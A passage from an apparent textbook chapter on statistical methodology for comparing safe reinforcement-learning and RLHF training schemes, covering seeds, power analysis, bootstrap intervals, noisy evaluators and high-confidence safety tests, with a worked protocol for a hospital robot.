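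Chittepu and colleagues report that choosing among whole answers performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the model. But the limit still applies to the average cost, so this method also allows safety compensation. They warn that $\lambda$ may be wrong if users' requests differ from the prompts used to choose it. A developer who chooses $\lambda$ using ordinary questions would probably set the penalty too low for people trying to provoke harmful answers.

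None of these experiments varied the number of human labels while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell from them how few would be enough. About 31,000 labelled pairs from the first round of Safe RLHF were enough to train a cost model that was still useful for a different language model. For new kinds of attack, the most useful answers to label are probably those that the cost model scores close to zero and those that it and a second judge classify differently.

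## What evidence shows that one scheme is better

Suppose one hospital robot learns from questions asked in a single batch, another learns from questions asked in four rounds, and the second enters a forbidden corridor half as often. Asking in rounds may explain the difference, but the second robot may also have had more answers, more training or better luck. The experimenter can give both robots the same number of answers and the same amount of training, but ruling out luck requires training many robots with each scheme.

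### A fair comparison

A fair comparison gives both schemes the same query budget, or the same hours of human time if one kind of question takes longer to answer. If the scheme with more labels wins, it is unclear whether the scheme or the extra labels made the difference. Wolf and colleagues' results are hard to interpret for this reason, because their later reward models had up to four times as many answers. Chirra and colleagues also compared unequal budgets, but RLSF usually won with fewer labels than its rivals, which strengthens the evidence for it.

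The schemes should also get the same number of environment steps and training updates. For a one-shot scheme, the step count includes steps taken while exploring before anyone answers a question.

Equal tuning matters just as much. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe reinforcement-learning methods on *CRAX*, a set of fast simulated safety tasks. On a task where a robot pushes a block, they lowered a general setting that controls how far the policy can move in each update. This raised the returns of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook another method that had looked better. An experimenter who tunes only their own method could easily mistake a gain like this for an effect of the method.

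The experimenter should choose the outcome measures before seeing any results, and report return and violations together. One workable rule is that a scheme is better if it causes fewer violations than the alternative and its return is at most 5% lower. Without such a rule, the experimenter may be tempted to emphasise whichever measure came out well.

Violations need counting both during and after training. For the count during training, Tomilin and colleagues use the average overshoot,

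$$\frac{1}{dT}\int_0^T \max\bigl(C(t)-d,\,0\bigr)\,dt,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit, $T$ is the length of training and $C(t)$ is the average cost of the policy at time $t$. If the hospital robot's limit is 2 forbidden steps per trip, and it averages 6 for the first quarter of training and 1 afterwards, the overshoot is 0.25 × 4/2, or 0.5. Its average cost over all of training is 2.25, which looks close to the limit only because the later caution offsets the early violations.

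In one task, a simulated humanoid had to run without breaking a speed limit. Four safety methods finished within the cost limit, but one of them had an average overshoot of more than 1 during training. Overshoot doesn't include unsafe behavior that the agent carries out only to generate material for feedback questions, so the experimenter has to count that separately.

### Why the seed is the unit of evidence

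A training scheme produces different policies from different random seeds. Running one policy for more test episodes measures its violation rate more precisely, but that policy is still only one example of what the scheme can produce, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed an anecdote.

With $n$ seeds, the experimenter first averages the test episodes within each seed, which leaves $n$ numbers. If these have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt{n}$.

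Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks to see how quickly the uncertainty shrank as they added seeds. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five. More seeds helped only slowly after that, and they settled on ten. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about ±30% with 20 seeds because the agent sometimes failed to learn anything useful.

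Using few seeds can also make results look more certain than they are. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

### Two of RLSF's comparisons, recomputed

Chirra and colleagues give each violation rate as a mean over six seeds with its standard error, which is enough to check how strong their evidence is. The rivals are safe distribution matching, covered earlier, and self-imitation, which copies trajectories that are both safe and high in return and avoids the rest. To compare two methods, divide the difference between their means by its standard error:

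$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}}.$$

With six seeds each and such unequal spreads, $t$ must exceed about 2.6 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Task and rival method | Rival's violation rate | RLSF's violation rate | $t$ | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle, self-imitation | 4.53% ± 4.00 | 0.54% ± 0.30 | 1.0 | −6 to 14 |
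| Point Circle, self-imitation | 35.21% ± 10.09 | 1.90% ± 0.09 | 3.3 | 7 to 59 |
| Car Circle, distribution matching | 6.20% ± 6.18 | 0.54% ± 0.30 | 0.9 | −10 to 22 |
| Point Circle, distribution matching | 11.43% ± 0.69 | 1.90% ± 0.09 | 13.7 | 8 to 11 |

On Car Circle, self-imitation's average violation rate was eight times RLSF's, but chance could easily produce a difference that large. A violation rate can't be negative, so six runs can have a mean of 4.53% and a standard error of 4.00% only if one run had a rate of roughly 25% and the other five averaged about half a percent or less. Five of the six self-imitation policies were therefore about as safe as RLSF's, and one was far less safe.

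On Car Circle, the important measure is how often each method fails badly. Self-imitation failed badly in one of six runs, and RLSF in none. But even if RLSF failed badly in 39% of runs, it would still have a 5% chance of avoiding a bad failure in all six, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two methods.

There is good evidence that RLSF is safer than self-imitation on Point Circle, although the difference could be anywhere from 7 to 59 percentage points. The evidence that RLSF is safer than distribution matching is stronger, and the estimated difference is much more precise. Both results apply to one task with a simulated evaluator that made no mistakes.

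Chirra and colleagues treat all violation rates below 1% as equally safe, which avoids overinterpreting small differences. But over a million steps, a rate of 0.9% means 9,000 violations and a rate of 0.1% means 1,000, a difference that would matter to a hospital.

### How many seeds and episodes

The number of seeds depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the experiment will detect it four times out of five. For a true difference of $\Delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, each scheme needs

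$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds. A difference of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 seeds per scheme. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to the training of language models, where the measured standard deviation between seeds was 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 seeds per version, a 3-point improvement takes 44, and a 2-point improvement takes about 99. Many published improvements are about 2 points, but almost nobody runs the 99 seeds per version needed to detect an improvement of that size.

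With six seeds, a comparison can reliably detect only differences of at least 1.6 standard deviations, and with three seeds, only those of at least 2.3. These figures are slightly optimistic for such small samples. Ye and Benton ran one or two seeds per method, so their results can support only the largest differences they found.

Pairing runs by random seed can reduce the number of seeds needed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains every version of a method from the same 50 seeds and averages the 50 differences. If the results within a pair have correlation $r$, the number of pairs needed is $1-r$ times the number above, so a correlation of 0.5 cuts 16 seeds to 8. But two runs with the same seed often diverge quickly, and pairing then reduces the number only slightly.

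Rare violations require far more data. Suppose one scheme's policies commit a violation in 1% of episodes and another's in 0.5%. Detecting this with 80% power takes

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01\times0.99+0.005\times0.995)}{(0.01-0.005)^2} \approx 4{,}700$$

independent episodes per scheme, which would contain about 47 violations for one and 23 for the other.

Episodes from the same seed aren't independent, because they share a policy. With $m$ episodes from each seed and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $N$ episodes provide only as much evidence as

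$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For violations, $\rho$ is the variance of the true rate between seeds divided by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average rate. The table shows what happens to 4,700 episodes from ten seeds, with an average rate of 1%.

| Standard deviation of the rate between seeds | $\rho$ | Equivalent independent episodes | Most that ten seeds could ever provide |
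|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,700 | no limit |
| 0.5 points | 0.0025 | 2,150 | 4,000 |
| 1 point | 0.0101 | 820 | 990 |
| 2 points | 0.0404 | 240 | 250 |

If rates vary by 2 points between seeds, ten seeds can never provide more evidence than 250 independent episodes, however long the experimenter tests each policy. Self-imitation on Car Circle is an extreme case, with a standard error of 4 points. A sample of 27 independent steps would give the same error, although a single episode has hundreds of steps.

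### When no violation appears

A test with no violations gives only an upper bound on the violation rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so the experimenter can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. The bound is about 1% after 300 episodes without a violation, and about 0.1% after 3,000.

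The bound depends on what the experimenter counts. Suppose ten robots each complete 100 trips without a violation. The 1,000 trips show that these ten robots have an average violation rate below 0.3%. They say much less about an eleventh robot, trained with a new seed. Ten good training runs out of ten are compatible with up to 26% of runs going wrong. (With so few runs, $3/n$ is too high, and the exact formula gives 26%.)

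Bounding the share of bad runs below 5% takes about 60 seeds with no failures. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses 50 seeds. If none of them fails, a slightly more cautious formula gives a 95% interval from 0% to 7.1% for that share.

### Combining results from many tasks

Most papers test a method on several tasks and combine the results into one overall score. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied how reliable such scores are. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Most papers on this benchmark used three or five runs and compared median scores, but the medians varied so much that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs.

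"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean instead of the mean or median. This is the average of the middle half of the normalised scores, pooled across all runs and tasks. Unlike the mean, it can't be dominated by a single very high score, and it needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

To measure uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap. This method randomly samples runs from each task, with replacement, until each task has its original number of runs, then calculates the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores forms the confidence interval. They found that these intervals are reliable with about ten runs per task but too narrow with three.

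*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap as the default. But the bootstrap needs more data than an interval based on the $t$-distribution, so the $t$ interval is better when the results are roughly normal.

Two methods' intervals can overlap even when the data show that one method is better. If their returns are 10 ± 2 and 13 ± 2, the intervals overlap between 11 and 12, but the interval for the difference is 3 ± 2.8, which excludes zero. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculate an interval for the difference itself. They also advise against reducing it to a verdict of "significant" or "not significant", because that verdict depends on the size of the experiment as well as the size of the effect.

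The interquartile mean summarizes return well but can hide rare safety failures. On Car Circle, it would exclude self-imitation's one terrible run, giving a violation rate of half a percent or less, about the same as RLSF's. For violations, experimenters should report the ordinary mean, the worst seed's result and the number of seeds over the limit.

If one training run in six goes badly wrong, an experiment with three seeds has a 58% chance of including no bad run. Bootstrapping can't correct for this because it only resamples the runs in the experiment, so the bootstrap confidence interval will be too narrow.

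Averaging costs over tasks can also hide a safety violation. If the limit is 1, normalised costs of 0.2 on one task and 1.6 on another average 0.9, which is within the limit even though the second task exceeds it.

### Best runs and repeated tests

Chirra and colleagues compare RLSF's average return with the best run of a method that knows the true cost. On Point Circle, RLSF averaged 36.4, which is 80% of the other method's best return of 45.3. RLSF's returns had a standard deviation of 1.78 × √6, or 4.4, and the best of six draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. RLSF's best run therefore probably had a return of about 42, or 93% of the other method's best. More than half of the apparent gap may come from comparing an average with a maximum.

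Agarwal and colleagues found a case where this kind of mismatch probably reversed a ranking. The paper on an algorithm called CURL reported scores based on a maximum, while the scores for an older algorithm, DER, came from the end of training, and CURL looked better. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER scored well above it. Keeping the best policy from any point in training creates the same bias, unless the experimenter retests that policy on fresh episodes.

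Running many comparisons also makes a false positive likely. The RLSF table covers 11 tasks, two rival methods and two outcomes, which allows 44 comparisons. If no method were better than another, about two would pass a 5% test by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.11%. The difference between RLSF and self-imitation on Point Circle has a p-value of about 2%, so it is not significant at this stricter threshold, while the difference from distribution matching easily is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings and misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni. The simplest remedy is to name one or two main comparisons before the experiment and treat the rest as ideas to test in the next experiment.

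### Evaluators who make mistakes

A scheme that works best with perfect answers may not work best with real ones. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated evaluators with human-like faults in *B-Pref* and measured how well algorithms perform with them. Some evaluators pay more attention to the end of a clip, some make random mistakes, some skip a query when both clips are poor, and some call similar clips equal. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts these faults to yes-or-no labels on single segments, the format that suits safety questions.

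The type of error matters as much as the number. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts two evaluators. One answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so most of its errors are on close comparisons. The other reverses 10% or 15% of its answers at random, including easy ones, and no reward function can explain the resulting answers.

Randomly reversing safety labels is a poor way to simulate human error. Suppose 20 of 1,000 segments are unsafe and a simulated evaluator mislabels 5% of each kind. It misses one violation and wrongly labels 49 safe segments "unsafe", so 72% of its "unsafe" labels are false alarms. A tired person probably misses many violations and raises few false alarms. An experiment should therefore set the two error rates separately.

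Errors may also depend on what the clip shows. For example, people might miss most violations that happen far from the camera. Collecting more answers averages out random mistakes but not these. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models such errors but leaves it to future studies to measure how often people make them.

Tests with real people have given mixed results. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), ratings from eight people trained policies almost as well as simulated ratings. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over several datasets fell only from 78.6 with simulated answers to 75.5 with human ones. But on one two-legged walker dataset, it fell from 108.1 to 90.8, far more than the variation between the five random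 seeds could explain.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human answers contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases on one dataset and 55% on another, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper treats the disagreement as noise, but people may also have been judging something the reward function leaves out. If so, the trained policy would score worse on the reward function even if it did what people wanted.

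The choice of judge can also change the result. Chittepu and colleagues tested their method for choosing among a language model's answers using two sources of scores. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, compared with 0.13 when the scores came from separate reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini seemed to give good answers high scores for both qualities, so changing the penalty for harm hardly affected its scores. Before running an experiment about a trade-off, researchers should check that the judge can distinguish the two qualities.

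### Testing whether one policy is safe enough

A hospital also has to decide whether the policy it has trained is safe enough to use. An average cost just below the limit is weak evidence, because the next sample might be above it. A high-confidence test therefore requires an upper bound on the cost to be below the limit.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a test into the training of language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

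1. Set some prompts aside for the safety test.
2. Train the model on the others with a stricter cost limit than necessary, so that it is likely to pass.
3. Let the model answer the $m$ reserved prompts. If the predicted costs have a mean of $\bar{c}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, accept the model only if

$$\bar{c} + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of accepting an unsafe model, and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from the $t$-distribution. Otherwise the program returns "No Solution Found".

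With $\delta = 0.1$ and a large sample, $t_{1-\delta}$ is 1.28. Suppose the limit is 0 and the model's costs have a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 8. On 4,000 prompts the upper bound is −0.04, so the model passes. On 1,000 prompts with the same mean, the upper bound would be 0.12 and the model would fail. The test fails a model when there is too little evidence that it meets the limit, which is the right default for safety.

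In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. By the $3/n$ rule, this shows that the failure rate is below about 10%, which is barely enough to confirm the guaranteed maximum of 10%. The trials also resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent. In a separate experiment with five limits, HC-RLHF met all five and ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each result came from a single trial.

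HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to the average cost that its learned cost model predicts, on prompts like those in the test. Safe answers to some prompts can therefore offset unsafe answers to others (safety compensation), and the guarantee doesn't cover users who invent new attacks. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF, so an average below zero doesn't show that the answers are safe.

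Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee too. If a developer trains five unsafe models and tests each on fresh prompts with $\delta = 0.1$, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 41%.

Haroon and Fleming apply a high-confidence test to the training data, using the 200-label selection procedure described earlier. The procedure tests cut-offs in a fixed order, which avoids the problem of repeated tests. The program can approve a bad selection (one that is more than 25% unsafe) only if it passes the first bad cut-off it tests, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

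They checked this by redrawing the labelled sample 2,000 times for each task, seed and sample size. The program wrongly approved a selection in at most 7.8% of draws. However, the 10% limit covers all attempts, including those in which the program approves nothing. On the Ant task, it approved a selection in fewer than 1% of draws, and it was wrong every time. If a program approves a selection in only 20% of attempts, half of its approvals could be wrong without breaking the 10% limit. The developer therefore also needs to know how often the program approves a selection. Haroon and Fleming show how to estimate this from the same 200 labels.

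Safe data also doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 58.9, above the limit of 20. Haroon and Fleming therefore tested the finished policies as well. An upper confidence bound on the cost was within the limit for every seed on ten of the 15 tasks, compared with 12 when judged by the average cost alone. This test requires running the policy, so a real robot's policy should first be tested in a simulator.

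### A protocol for one batch against rounds

An experimenter could use a simulator to compare a one-shot scheme with an iterative one for the hospital robot. Each training run would have a budget of 2,000 safe-or-unsafe labels on short segments.

1. **Schemes.** In both, the robot first explores without feedback. The one-shot scheme chooses all 2,000 segments from this exploration. The iterative scheme chooses 500 from it and 500 from each of the next three policies, and trains on all the answers so far.
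2. **Equal conditions.** Both schemes get the same total number of environment steps and training updates, the same kind of cost model, and the same number of tuning runs. Seeds used for tuning don't count in the results.
3. **Outcomes.** The experimenter writes down three: the number of unsafe steps from the start of exploration to the end of training, the share of test episodes with a violation, and the return. A scheme wins if it clearly lowers one of the violation measures, doesn't clearly raise the other, and has a return at most 5% lower.
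4. **Seeds.** A pilot with five seeds per scheme shows how much the outcomes vary. A scheme has two chances to win, so each violation measure gets half of the 5% error rate. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation then takes about 20 seeds per scheme. Each pair of runs shares its exploration data, which may make the comparison more precise.
5. **Final test.** Every finished policy runs for 500 new episodes. This gives 10,000 episodes per scheme, but they can distinguish a violation rate of 1% from 0.5% only if rates vary between seeds by less than about 0.4 points. If the pilot shows more variation, the experimenter needs more seeds, not longer tests.
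6. **Evaluators.** The experiment runs first with perfect simulated answers, then with an evaluator that misses 20% of violations, and finally with people. At 4 seconds per label, the human version takes about 89 hours for all 40 runs. Each person should answer for both schemes over the same weeks, because evaluators improve with practice and later rounds would otherwise get better answers.
7. **Report.** The results include every seed, the average difference in each outcome with a confidence interval, the worst seed for each scheme, and the number of seeds over the safety limit.

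The interval matters most when the experiment doesn't show that either scheme is better. If the interval for the difference in violation rate runs from −0.1 to 0.1 percentage points, the two schemes are about equally safe and the hospital can choose the more convenient one. If it runs from −2 to 3 points, the experiment was too small to show whether one scheme is safer.
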